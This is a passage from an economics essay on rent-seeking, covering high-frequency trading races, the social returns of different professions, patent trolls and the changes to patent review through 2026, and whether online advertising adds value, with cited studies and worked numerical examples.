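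They conclude that finance draws away too few people to affect growth. Jones's equation suggests that their data could not have shown the effect anyway. If 3% of researchers left in a constant population with growth of 1% a year, growth would at first drop to 0.97%, and knowledge would end up about 1% lower than otherwise (with λ = 1 and d = 3). No comparison of national growth rates could detect a change of 0.03 percentage points. Their results are good evidence against a large loss but not against a small one.

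Value added is also a flawed measure of what finance contributes. If a fund manager charges clients $1 million for advice that does them no good, the $1 million counts as value added, so a sector that gets better at capturing money from others can appear to contribute more. The pay data leave out business owners' income and profits from stock options, so they probably miss some of the largest rewards. The data end in 2005, before the financial crisis.

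### High-speed trading

Researchers can measure rent-seeking much more directly in high-speed share trading. When news makes a share worth more, fast trading firms race to buy it at the old price before the seller can cancel the offer. They all see the same news, but exchanges handle orders one at a time, so a firm that is a few millionths of a second ahead gets the profit.

Ordinary exchange records show only the winner's trade, so researchers could not use them to tell a race from a normal purchase. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in 2015. These roughly 2.2 billion messages include failed attempts to trade. The paper counts a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price almost simultaneously,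 and at least one succeeded and one failed.

For the 100 largest companies, each share had about 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner usually beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races cost investors roughly £5 for every £100,000 traded, or about £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues scale this up by trading volume and volatility to estimate a cost of about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

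The British figure is a measurement and doesn't depend on comparing countries. The world figure is calculated as if other exchanges worked like London's, and it excludes currencies, bonds and futures. Aquilina and colleagues also calculate that trading would cost investors 17% less if exchanges removed the races, for example by briefly collecting orders and handling them together. This is a model prediction, since London had not tried it.

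The $5 billion is the prize, and the waste is what firms spend trying to win it. By Tullock's raffle formula, six equal rivals would spend five sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion, on faster cables, radio links and programmers. If all of that paid for engineers at $400,000 each, it would employ about 10,000 people. They may be very able, but the world has millions of researchers. The races are as clear a case of rent-seeking as any in the evidence, but they are too small to noticeably slow the growth of the world economy. Electronic trading as a whole has also lowered investors' trading costs, mostly in its early years.

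### Private and social returns by profession

Lockwood and colleagues tried to estimate what each profession adds to or takes from everyone else's income. Their study is an earlier version of the 2017 one that Glode and Ordoñez cite. The main estimates for the United States in 2005 are:

| Profession | Share of US income | Effect on everyone else, % of US income | Effect on everyone else per dollar earned |
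|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | +$9.28 |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | +$2.28 |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | +$0.15 |
| Management | 12.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | −$0.10 |
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | −$0.33 |

On these figures, even finance and law add more than they take. A financier, for example, costs others only 33 cents for each dollar he earns. Together the two professions take about 1.6% of national income from everybody else. Research adds far more to society's income. Somebody who could earn $200,000 in finance or $100,000 in research would add $134,000 by choosing finance and more than $1 million by choosing research.

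Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are fragile. They take the numbers for law and engineering from the 1991 regressions, reinterpreting the effect on growth as a one-off effect on output, and call this extrapolation "speculative at best". The finance figure is what investors pay for funds that try to beat the market, minus what funds that follow the market would charge. They treat all of it as a loss because share prices have not become better at predicting company earnings since 1960. For medicine and sales, they found no usable estimates and entered zero.

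The estimate for research is based on how much people would pay for the extra years of life that medical research has given them. It may be too low because it leaves out all other research, or too high because some of the gains credited to medicine may have had other causes. Another method, based on how much companies near universities benefit, gives 2.7% of national income instead of 16.7%. The researcher in the example would then add $250,000, which is still more than the financier adds. The estimate for management is just as uncertain. Lockwood and colleagues assume that managers earn what they contribute, but a study of executive pay implies that they take 7.7% of national income from others. If that is right, managers take much more from others than people in finance and law combined.

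They then simulated how taxes would change people's choice of profession. High tax rates on high incomes shrink the difference in take-home pay between a banker and a scientist, so more people choose the work they like. The best income tax in the model has a top rate of 37%, close to the actual US rate. It makes people 1.2% better off than no income tax, and 0.8% better off than the 2005 system. Few people change profession because of it, since a financier and a surgeon with the same income pay the same tax. Finance employs 5.7% of skilled workers with no income tax and 5.3% with the best one. Even the much higher tax rates of 1980 only lower this to 4.7%, so tax cuts explain little of the growth in finance.

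The result also depends on the assumption that people in the top 1% of ability in one profession would be in the top 1% in any other, which earlier critics of the talent theory would dispute. When Lockwood and colleagues relax this assumption moderately, the best top tax rate falls from 37% to 12%, because people who are exceptionally good at finance are then less likely to be good at something else.

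Paying researchers more does far better in the simulation, but the size of the gain is hard to believe. In the basic model, each extra researcher benefits society so much that the best subsidy is unlimited. If researchers get in one another's way, the best subsidy is nearly four times their pay, 45% of skilled workers become researchers and people are 37% better off. If the benefits to others diminish as the professions grow, a subsidy of 120% makes people almost 100% better off. These results differ so much that the model is unreliable for changes this large. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it suggests that having too few researchers does more harm than having too many lawyers and financiers.

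### Barriers facing women and Black workers

A different kind of misallocation can have large effects because it involves much of the population. White men made up 94% of doctors and lawyers in the United States in 1960, but only 62% in 2010. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) assumes that women and Black men were born with as much talent for these jobs as white men. If so, the change implies that barriers in schools and workplaces had kept many of them out.

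Hsieh and colleagues use a model in which people choose the occupation where their own talents earn most, given the barriers they face. They estimate that better use of talent explains between 20% and 40% of growth in output per person over the fifty years. If growth was 2% a year, this is 0.4 to 0.8 points a year, enough to make output per person 22% to 49% higher by the end. In an earlier version, they put the share at 15% to 20% of growth in output per worker. The changes in occupations are observed, but the growth figures depend on the model, and nobody can check them against a United States where the barriers stayed.

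These figures don't measure the damage from rent-seeking. The barriers kept more than half the population from choosing jobs freely, while finance and law employ a little over 1% of US workers. In the model, a job's value is also measured by its pay, so a woman who became a lawyer counts as a gain for the economy even if her work is rent-seeking.

In Murphy and colleagues' theory, keeping a minority out of rent-seeking jobs can speed up growth, because its most able members go into business instead. They suggest this may have happened with Jews in Europe and the Chinese in Malaysia. By the same logic, if American legal work had been mostly rent-seeking, opening it to women would have slowed growth. The US data don't show that it did, but too many other things have affected growth since 1960 for the data to settle the question.

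In an economy with a constant population, removing barriers raises output per person as people move into work that suits them better. The extra growth ends once they have moved.

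## Patent trolling

Patent disputes are easier to study than rent-seeking across whole economies, because researchers can count the lawsuits and ask companies what they paid. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In return, the owner publishes how the invention works. Owners can sue without making the invention themselves, even if the company they sue developed it independently.

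A patent assertion entity buys patents and demands payment from companies that it accuses of using them. Critics call these entities patent trolls, after the fairy-tale troll who demands a toll for crossing a bridge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of the “Patent Trolls” Debate*, the accused companies have often developed the technology on their own before they hear of the patent. Most statistics cover a broader group, non-practising entities, which also includes inventors who enforce their own patents, former manufacturers that now earn their income from old patents and, in some counts, universities.

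### Why a weak claim can be profitable

Suppose an assertion entity demands $200,000 from a company over a patent that a court would probably declare invalid. If the company fought the case to a verdict, it would spend $500,000 on legal fees and have a 10% chance of owing $1 million in damages, for an average total of $600,000. Paying the $200,000 therefore saves it $400,000 on average. Even a company certain to win would save $300,000 by paying, because each side in a US patent case normally pays its own lawyers.

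The company could still refuse to settle. If a trial would cost the owner $300,000 and bring in $100,000 on average, the owner would rather drop the case. But the early stages of a lawsuit are cheap for an owner with no products and expensive for the company, which may have to hire experts and search through years of emails and design documents. The owner can also use the same patent against many companies. If 20 of them pay $200,000 each, it collects $4 million. Any one of them could spend $500,000 to have the patent declared invalid and save the other 19 a total of $3.8 million, but the others would have no duty to share the bill.

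Vague patents make these demands harder to dismiss. A patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define the invention, set its legal boundaries. A drug claim can name a specific molecule, while a claim to a way of sending data between devices might cover thousands of products. The White House's *Patent Assertion and US Innovation* attributes much of the assertion entities' success to the difficulty of defining clear boundaries for software patents.

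Chien (2011), in *From Arms Race to Marketplace*, describes how technology companies amassed patents for years to deter rivals from suing, since a company that sued could expect to be sued back. This defence doesn't work against patent trolls, because a firm that makes no products infringes nobody's patents.

Small settlements are common. The US Federal Trade Commission examined the records of 22 assertion entities for 2009 to 2014. In 2016 it reported that about three quarters of the licences from entities that relied on lawsuits brought in less than $300,000, which it considered less than the cost of even the early stages of a defence.

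### What the claims cost companies

*The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes* (Bessen and Meurer, 2014) estimates that non-practising entities cost the companies they targeted $29 billion in 2011. The estimate is based on a survey by RPX, which sells protection against patent lawsuits. RPX invited about 250 companies, and 82 supplied figures for lawsuits that began between 2005 and 2011. The costs include outside lawyers and payments to patent owners but not the companies' own staff time.

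| Cost of one lawsuit to the defendant | Revenue below $1 billion | Revenue above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average legal costs | $0.42 million | $1.52 million |
| Average payment to the patent owner | $1.33 million | $7.27 million |
| Average total | $1.75 million | $8.79 million |
| Median total | $0.32 million | $0.65 million |

Nuisance suits may be typical, but a few enormous cases raise the averages far above the medians. BlackBerry's maker, for example, paid $612.5 million to settle with NTP, whose patents were of doubtful validity. For large companies, the most expensive 5% of lawsuits accounted for about two thirds of the total cost. That is fewer than 40 of the 784 resolved cases in the survey, so a handful of settlements could change the national estimate by billions.

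*Analyzing the Role of Non-Practicing Entities in the Patent System* (Schwartz and Kesan, 2014) argues that the survey exaggerates the cost. Companies buy RPX's services because they face expensive lawsuits, so its clients and contacts are a poor sample of all defendants. Of the 82 companies surveyed, 72% were publicly listed, compared with 14% of all defendants. Bessen and Meurer checked their figures against the accounts of ten listed patent-assertion firms, whose licensing income came to $3.8 million per defendant, the same as the survey implies. Schwartz and Kesan reply that listed firms probably demand more than others, so the match may only show that both samples are too high.

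They call $29 billion the highest possible figure. It probably overstates payments to patent owners, but it leaves out the legal costs of patent owners and courts, as well as companies that paid before being sued. These disputes could therefore cost more in total than the survey suggests, even if the average payment is lower.

Their other objection, which matters more for crowding out, is that about 77% of the $29 billion was paid to patent owners, which economists count as a transfer. If the patent is valid and the company used the invention, the payment is the reward that patent law promises. Bessen and Meurer answer that the cost gives a company less reason to innovate, whether the money goes to lawyers or to a patent owner. This is true of the company that pays, but the payment could also encourage the recipient to innovate. The overall effect on invention depends on whether the money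 reaches inventors and whether their patents justified the payment.

### Targets and patents

*Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) finds that non-practising entities tend to sue firms with a lot of cash, even when the cash belongs to a part of the business unrelated to the alleged infringement. For instance, a company that makes printers and medical scanners is more likely to be sued over a printer patent when its scanner business does well. Lawsuits between product companies don't follow this pattern. The difference is consistent with opportunism by non-practising entities, but product companies also often sue to get a rival's product off the market, and the rival's cash matters less for that.

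Cohen and colleagues report that the targeted firms substantially reduced their innovative activity after settling or losing in court. They found no sign that much of the money reached inventors, and no increase in innovation in the industries where non-practising entities are most active. Firms that settle may differ from firms that fight and win, so part of the decline could have other causes. *Empirical Evidence on the Behavior and Impact of Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2015), a survey of the evidence, adds that it is mainly large patent buyers, not small inventors, that target firms with cash.

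Bessen and Meurer describe a study by Catherine Tucker of lawsuits that the patent assertion firm Acacia brought against several makers of medical imaging software. The defendants' sales of that software fell by a third compared with sales by firms that Acacia did not sue. Tucker found that the defendants had stopped making small improvements to the product, and she suspected they feared that improvements would weaken their legal position. If so, companies may hold back improvements even when they can afford both the lawyers and the research.

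*Crafting Intellectual Property Rights* (Feng and Jaravel, 2020) traces the problem to the Patent Office. Some examiners are stricter than others, and applications are assigned to them largely by chance, so differences between the patents that examiners grant mostly reflect the examiners and not the inventions. Assertion entities overwhelmingly buy patents granted by lenient examiners. Those patents are more likely to end up in court and to turn out invalid. In the paper's 2016 draft, lenient examiners' patents tend to cover small advances in vaguely worded claims.

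Ordinary companies sue over similar patents, so a law that targeted only assertion entities would leave much of the problem in place. The results also weaken an old argument for quick examination, that careful checks are wasteful because few patents ever matter in court. If assertion entities can find and buy badly examined patents, the few that reach court will include many of the worst.

### The defence of assertion entities

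An inventor who can't afford to sue has little protection against a large company that uses the invention without permission. In the early 1850s, the sewing-machine company I. M. Singer refused to pay Elias Howe for his patented lockstitch until Howe took it to court. Schwartz and Kesan point out that an assertion entity can buy the patent from an inventor like Howe and take on the risk of the lawsuit. They also report that inventors, or companies they had formed, filed 20% to 30% of the 2010 lawsuits by firms without products, and that such inventors usually keep most of the money.

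Selling patents can also make it easier to start a company. If a start-up has an 80% chance of failing and its patents would then sell for $1 million, the prospect of that sale is worth $800,000 to its investors. The Council for Innovation Promotion, a group that campaigns for stronger patents, makes this argument in its *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026). The argument holds for small firms that sell patents, but their gain depends on how much of the eventual settlement reaches them.

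*The Patent Troll* (Abrams, Akcigit and colleagues, 2019) uses private financial data from non-practising entities, which normally keep their licence fees secret. The data cover tens of thousands of patents between 1987 and 2014, according to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, *Are Patent Trolls Stick-Up Artists or Just Benign Middlemen*. The entities tended to buy from small firms, as the middleman defence predicts, but they also favoured patents likely to lead to lawsuits. Patents closer to the licensee's business earned higher fees, which suggests that fees reflect more than the cost of defending a lawsuit.

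Innovation that builds on existing patents fell in fields where non-practising entities had bought patents. In one model, these entities encourage the original inventors but discourage companies that develop the inventions further. Their lawsuits protect inventors with little harm to innovation if most infringers are copiers who invent nothing, but discourage innovation if most infringers reached the same idea independently. An earlier version of Cohen and colleagues' paper similarly finds that lawsuits can support small inventors until frivolous ones become too easy to bring, when the cost of defence drives out some firms that would have innovated without infringing anything.

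Licences could also help if they came with technical knowledge that the buyer lacked. Robin Feldman and Mark Lemley surveyed people on the paying side of patent licences and reported in 2015 that companies that pay after a demand rarely get new products or technology in return, and mostly pay to continue what they were already doing. The same was true when the demand came from a product company or a university. The respondents had reason to play down what they received, but the finding fits the evidence that many targets already had the technology.

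### How much creation patent trolling crowds out

The 2011 estimates allow a rough comparison of the money transferred, the legal work used up and the invention deterred. US output that year was about $15.6 trillion.

| Effect in 2011 | Rough size | Share of US output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money transferred to patent owners | $22 billion | 0.14% | Unrepresentative survey |
| Defendants' legal costs | $7 billion | 0.04% | Leaves out staff time |
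| Patent owners' legal costs | $7 billion if lawyers keep a third of payments | 0.05% | Assumed share |
| Invention deterred | Unknown | Unknown | No national estimate |

The legal work is the clearest case of crowding out. At $400,000 a year per person, including offices and assistants, the $14 billion would pay for about 35,000 people. Many patent lawyers trained as engineers or scientists, so they are closer than most lawyers to the people in Murphy and colleagues' theory, who could succeed in either law or invention. The United States had about 1.25 million researchers in 2011. If all 35,000 people had also been researchers, research effort would have been less than 3% higher. In Jones's equation with a constant population, d = 3 and λ = 1, that would eventually raise knowledge by about 0.9%. The actual loss is smaller, because most of the 35,000 would not have become researchers.

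Deterred invention could do more damage. US companies spent about $294 billion on research in 2011. If the companies that paid the $29 billion took a fifth of it from their research budgets, total business research would fall 2%, and a permanent cut of that size would eventually lower knowledge by about 0.7% in the same equation. If they took all of it from research, the loss would be about 3.4%. These estimates are probably too high because they leave out research in other countries and research funded by patent income. However, they also leave out projects that companies drop for fear of a lawsuit, the effect Tucker suspected, which would make the loss larger.

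An earlier study by Bessen, Meurer and Jennifer Ford put the loss much higher. They measured how far defendants' share prices fell after a lawsuit and estimated losses of about $80 billion a year for listed US companies, or more than $300 billion over four years. A 2016 article in Regulation, the Cato Institute's magazine, criticizes government reports for relying on these figures, because the methods were opaque and had not been peer reviewed. A fall in share price also includes the payments themselves and investors' guesses about future lawsuits, so it doesn't measure how much invention was lost. Patent trolling is a clear example of rent-seeking, but on this evidence it can take away only a small part of the growth that a constant population needs.

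### Lawsuits and patent reviews since 2025

Lawsuits have increased recently but remain well below their peak. RPX counted 5,842 defences against non-practising entities in 2011, when many patent owners sued early to avoid a new limit on suing several companies at once. RPX's *E-Seller Litigation Remained Lower in Q4 Following Rule Changes in Key Districts* (2026) reports that these entities added 2,236 defendants in 2025, 18.7% more than in 2024. RPX counted the two figures slightly differently, but if the cost per defendant had stayed the same, the total would have been roughly $11 billion in 2025, compared with $29 billion in 2011.

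The figures below come from Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* for 2025 and, for later months, its *Patent Dispute Report* (2026). Unified Patents has an interest in the subject because it defends its member companies against patent claims, but its total for 2025 is close to the 4,532 cases that Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports from Docket Navigator, another data company.

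| United States | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent lawsuits | 4,053 | 4,531 | About 3,090 |
| Share by non-practising entities | 51.8% | 55.4% | About 53% |
| Petitions for review by Patent Office judges | 1,361 | 1,281 | 307 |
| Requests for reexamination | 437 | 726 | 787 |

The collapse in petitions follows changes to inter partes review. Since 2012, this procedure has let companies ask Patent Office judges to cancel a patent because the invention was obvious or not new. A review costs less than a trial, which limits what an assertion entity can demand. If the company in the example could get the patent cancelled for $150,000, it would have little reason to pay $200,000.

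During 2025 the Patent Office began rejecting many more petitions for procedural reasons, such as a court case already under way. The share of petitions that led to a review fell from 82% in January to 19% in August. In an October memorandum, *Director Institution of AIA Trial Proceedings* (Squires, 2025), the Office's director, John Squires, took over these decisions from the judges. The same day, the Office proposed rules that would require rejection in many cases. *All Quiet on the PTAB Front* (Crouch, 2025) lists three: when the claims have already survived a challenge elsewhere, when a court is likely to decide first, and when the challenger won't give up similar arguments in court.

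C4IP defends these limits because small patent owners can face repeated challenges to the same patent. In more than 80% of reviews, the challenger is also disputing the patent in court, and 54% of petitions are among several against the same patent. An owner who wins still has to pay to defend the patent again when a different company files. The proposed rules could reduce this cost to inventors, but they would also protect bad patents, since a claim that survived a weak challenge could then avoid a stronger one.

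The rule-making itself has attracted rent-seeking. Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* reports dozens of meetings between a White House agency and groups on both sides. According to Unified Patents, Coke Morgan Stewart, the official who designed the 2025 limits, left in July 2026 for a lobbying job at C4IP. The proposed rules were still with the White House in the autumn. *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* (Quinn, 2026) reports that on 16 November Squires returned part of the decision to the judges but kept the power to reject petitions on procedural grounds.

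Companies have partly switched to reexamination, an older procedure in which the Office checks the patent again but the challenger takes no part after filing the request. Even so, total challenges in the first nine months of 2026 were 27% lower than a year earlier.

The timing of the rise in lawsuits doesn't fit well with weaker review as the cause. RPX's count of defendants had already risen 22% in 2024, before the changes. RPX's *Q1 in Review* (2026) reports that non-practising entities added 18% fewer defendants in the first quarter of 2026, when review was hard to get, than a year before. Bloomberg Government's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026) suggests that owners were concentrating on fewer, more valuable cases. In the third quarter, non-practising entities filed 650 lawsuits, 28% more than in the quarter before, and more than half of them were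 in one court district, eastern Texas.

### Europe's Unified Patent Court

The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, can ban a product in 18 European Union countries with one judgment. The loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, so a weak claim is riskier for an assertion entity than in the United States. But European judges usually order an infringer to stop selling, whereas since a Supreme Court decision in 2006, US courts have rarely done this for patent owners that don't make products. A company may pay far more than its legal costs to avoid a ban in so many countries.

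Claimants filed 206 infringement actions at Europe's Unified Patent Court in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024, and non-practising entities' share of claimants rose from 18.3% to 21.8%. A February 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court also allows the Unified Patent Court to decide some claims about infringement outside its member countries if the defendant is based in one of them (RPX, 2026). New actions and appeals have since fallen, to 184 in the third quarter of 2026 from 242 a year earlier. The court's caseload is small compared with America's, and most claimants still make products.

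### AI in drafting and asserting patents

Patent lawyers use language models to draft applications, and software companies sell tools that compare a patent's claims with descriptions of products on sale. The tools produce claim charts, which plaintiffs use to argue infringement by matching each part of a claim to a feature of the product. In 2024 the US Patent Office told lawyers that they are still responsible for checking anything AI helps them file. In October 2025 the Office began a trial that gives some applicants the results of an AI search for earlier inventions before an examiner starts work.

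AI's effect on the number of lawsuits is unknown because the litigation counts don't show which suits AI helped prepare. In the settlement example, if AI halved the company's defence costs to $250,000, the most it would pay to avoid a trial would drop from $600,000 to $350,000. But if AI cut the cost of preparing each claim from $20,000 to $2,000, the owner could profitably pursue companies that would pay only $10,000. Small companies would be the most likely new targets, and 82% of defendants in Bessen and Meurer's data already had revenue below $100 million.

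Cheap drafting could also lead to more weak patents. Applicants can now produce many variations on a claim at little cost, and lenient examiners already grant vague claims. Better automatic searches would help examiners reject claims to things that already exist, but would not make vague claims clearer.

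## Online advertising

Online advertising is a much larger business than patent trolling, with US revenue of about $259 billion in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body. That is roughly 0.9% of US output. Online advertising is also harder to classify, because the same advertisement can inform one reader about a useful product, draw another away from a rival shop and help fund the news article beside it.

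### From the page to the auction

Adtech is the software and markets that target, auction and measure online advertisements. When somebody opens a newspaper's website, the newspaper's ad server, the program that decides what fills each advertising space, offers the space to one or more exchanges while the page loads. Each exchange sends advertisers' buying tools a description of the page and an identifier for the visitor, such as a cookie (a small file that lets companies recognise the same browser later). The tools predict how likely the visitor is to buy, and bid accordingly.

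If a shoe shop earns $40 on each sale and its bidding tool predicts one sale for every 10,000 ad views, a view is worth 0.4 cents. Somebody who left a pair of shoes in the shop's online basket yesterday might be twenty times as likely to buy, so the tool would bid up to 8 cents to show them an ad. The highest bid wins, usually within a fraction of a second. Google reported a load of 55 million bid requests per second in a court filing.

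Google's search engine and Meta's social networks run their own auctions, which take account of how likely people are to click as well as how much advertisers bid. A bid of $2 a click with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents a view, so it beats a bid of $3 with a 0.5% chance, which is worth 1.5 cents.

The tools then record whether the person who saw the advertisement bought anything, and usually credit the sale to the last advertisement that person clicked or saw. But a shopper who already had shoes in the basket might well have bought them anyway. The better the tools get at finding likely buyers, the more sales they credit to advertisements that did not cause them.

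Google keeps most of what advertisers pay for space on its own search pages. On other websites, the money passes through several companies. In 2020 the accounting firm PwC traced spending by 15 large advertisers for ISBA, the British advertisers' association, and found that publishers received 51% of it. Agencies, buying tools and exchanges took about 34%, and PwC could not trace the other 15%. When PwC repeated the study, publishers received 65% and only 3% was untraced. Both studies covered well-known brands and publishers, so they probably reflect the better-run part of the market.

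### Information, persuasion and taking customers from rivals

Economists have three main views of what advertising does. The first is that it creates value by informing people that a product exists or what it costs. Lee Benham's *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972) found that glasses cost about a quarter more in US states that restricted eyeglass advertising, because sellers there had less reason to compete on price.

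On the second view, advertising changes what people want. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) found that pharmacists are much less likely than other shoppers to pay extra for brand-name painkillers when a shop's own version has the same ingredients. Many customers seem to pay extra because of a belief that advertising helped create. Some may get real comfort from a familiar brand, though, and economists have no agreed way to measure that benefit when advertising has changed the tastes they would use to measure it.

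On the third view, advertising moves customers from one firm to another without changing total sales, and only this effect is plain capture. Most campaigns do some of each. *Ask Your Doctor?* (Sinkinson and Starc, 2019) estimates that 10% more television advertising for a statin, a type of cholesterol drug, raised the company's revenue by 0.76%, while 10% more advertising by a rival lowered it by 0.55%. The same increase in advertising also raised sales of unadvertised drugs by 0.2%, so some patients got a treatment they would otherwise have missed.

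Advertising that only takes customers from rivals can persist even when all the firms would prefer that they all stopped. Suppose two pizza chains evenly split a town's 10,000 regular customers, each worth $20 a year in profit, and a year of advertising costs a chain $30,000. If only one chain advertises, it takes 2,000 customers from the other. If both do, the campaigns cancel out and each keeps its 5,000 customers.

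| Annual profit | Chain B does not advertise | Chain B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Chain A does not advertise | A $100,000, B $100,000 | A $60,000, B $110,000 |
| Chain A advertises | A $110,000, B $60,000 | A $70,000, B $70,000 |

A earns $10,000 more by advertising, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore advertise, and each earns $70,000 instead of the $100,000 it would earn if neither advertised. If only A stopped, it would save $30,000 but lose customers worth $40,000.

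Society loses less than the $60,000 the chains spend. The part that becomes profit for a local newspaper or a search engine is a transfer, and it may pay for something people value. The loss is the time and equipment used to make, place and measure the advertisements.

The chains could agree to stop, but competition law makes that risky. The online seller 1-800 Contacts settled trademark disputes with rival contact lens sellers by agreeing that neither side would advertise on searches for the other's name. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission ruled that these agreements harmed shoppers, who saw fewer advertisements for cheaper sellers. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 2021. Both positions are reasonable, because an advertisement that takes a customer from a rival may also tell that customer about a lower price.

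### Experiments on whether advertisements add sales

The best-known experiment, reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015), took place at eBay. When the company stopped paying for advertisements on searches that included the word "eBay", 99.5% of the traffic from them came through the free links instead. The researchers then switched off eBay's other search advertisements on Google for about two months in a random selection of US regions. Sales there fell by well under 1%, which they could not distinguish from no change. They estimated that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these advertisements, but the estimate was very uncertain, and a loss of only a few cents was also plausible. An ordinary comparison of spending and sales in the same data implied a return of more than 1,000%.

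eBay's advertisements brought in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on advertising to regular customers who would have come anyway. eBay was already famous, so a little-known shop could get a very different result.

*Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (Simonov, Nosko and Rao, 2018) describes experiments on Bing with thousands of brands. When no competitor advertised on searches for a brand's name, the brand's own advertisement there raised its visits by only 1% to 4%. The advertisement was worth considerably more when competitors had bought space on the same page, because it stopped them from taking some of the brand's traffic. Like the pizza chains, brands may be paying largely to keep customers they already had.

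Most firms cannot measure their returns nearly as well. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao analysed 25 large experiments by US retailers and financial firms. For the median campaign, the plausible range for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. In one of their calculations, average sales during a campaign are $7 a person, with a standard deviation of $75 because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents a person and the firm earns 50 cents on each dollar of sales, so the campaign breaks even if sales rise by 28 cents a person and returns 25% if they rise by 35 cents. That 7-cent difference is hard to detect when sales vary so much.

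A firm needs roughly 370,000 people in each group to distinguish a rise of 35 cents from no effect, which requires a standard error of about 17.5 cents. It needs about 9 million people in each group to distinguish a 25% return from breaking even, a difference of 7 cents. Few firms can run a test that large, so many don't know whether their advertising is profitable, and wasteful spending can go unnoticed for years.

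Statistical methods don't reliably replace experiments for measuring the effect of advertising. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) compared the results of 15 Facebook experiments with estimates from standard non-experimental methods for the same campaigns. For half of the experiments, the non-experimental estimate of the rise in purchases was off by a factor of three or more. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) made a similar comparison for 663 Facebook experiments, using more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes close to a purchase, the median experiment found a rise of 5%, while the better of the two statistical methods estimated 24%.

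Still, the effect is above zero in most of these trials. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, pooled 432 experiments on Google's display network and found that the median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's site by 17% and sales or sign-ups by 8%. But each experiment measured only one advertiser's sales, so even a perfect experiment of this type cannot show how much of the gain was captured from competitors and how much came from people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

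### Free services and small firms

Advertising also pays for search engines, maps, video and email that people use without charge. Official output statistics mostly leave out what these services are worth to users, so economists have asked people how much money they would want in exchange for giving them up. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) found that the median American in 2017 wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $322 to go without social media. US online advertising comes to about $760 a person each year. Customers may pay most of this through higher prices, but on these figures the services are worth much more to them than that.

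The comparison is too favourable to advertising. People usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the researchers could enforce only some of the choices. Search engines would also survive without advertising, because companies could charge a subscription. The loss would fall on people who went without search as a result, even though serving one more user costs almost nothing.

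Social media may be worth less to users than the amount they ask for to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if their friends stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everybody at their university leave, themselves included. People in this position use the service largely because others do, so the payment they ask for to leave is weak evidence of whether the service makes them better off.

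Advertisements seem to bother users less than one might expect. For years, Facebook has shown no advertisements to a randomly chosen group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, some of them at Meta, surveyed about 53,000 people inside and outside that group. The median user wanted about $32 a month to give up Facebook, and users who saw no advertisements did not value it detectably more than those who did. Either the advertisements do little harm, or they are useful often enough to offset the harm.

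Small firms have the most to gain from targeting, because they can't afford to advertise to everyone. A shop that sells left-handed guitars would waste nearly all of a television campaign. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps on its phones to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and many users refused. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024), Aridor, Che and colleagues found that online sellers that relied heavily on Meta's advertisements lost more than a third of their revenue relative to others after the change, and that smaller sellers accounted for most of the loss.

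In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues tested the same question by withholding data about people's activity outside Meta's apps from a random part of many advertisers' campaigns. The median cost of gaining a customer rose from about $44 to $60, or 37%, and small advertisers suffered more than large ones. Meta had an interest in this result and employed some of the researchers, but an independent team found a loss of similar size with other data.

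These studies show that targeting helps small sellers find buyers. They don't show what buyers did when those sellers couldn't reach them. If someone looking for a left-handed guitar bought a similar guitar from a large retailer, the retailer gained most of what the small shop lost, and the economy lost only the benefit of a better match. If the buyer never found a left-handed guitar, the shop's loss was also a loss to the economy.

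### The fees of a dominant intermediary

The clearest rent in online advertising is the fee charged by a middleman that customers cannot avoid. Google owns the leading ad server for publishers, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), the leading exchange, AdX, and the tool that most small advertisers use to buy ads. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and exchanges on the open web and illegally tied the two products together. She rejected a third claim, about advertisers' networks.

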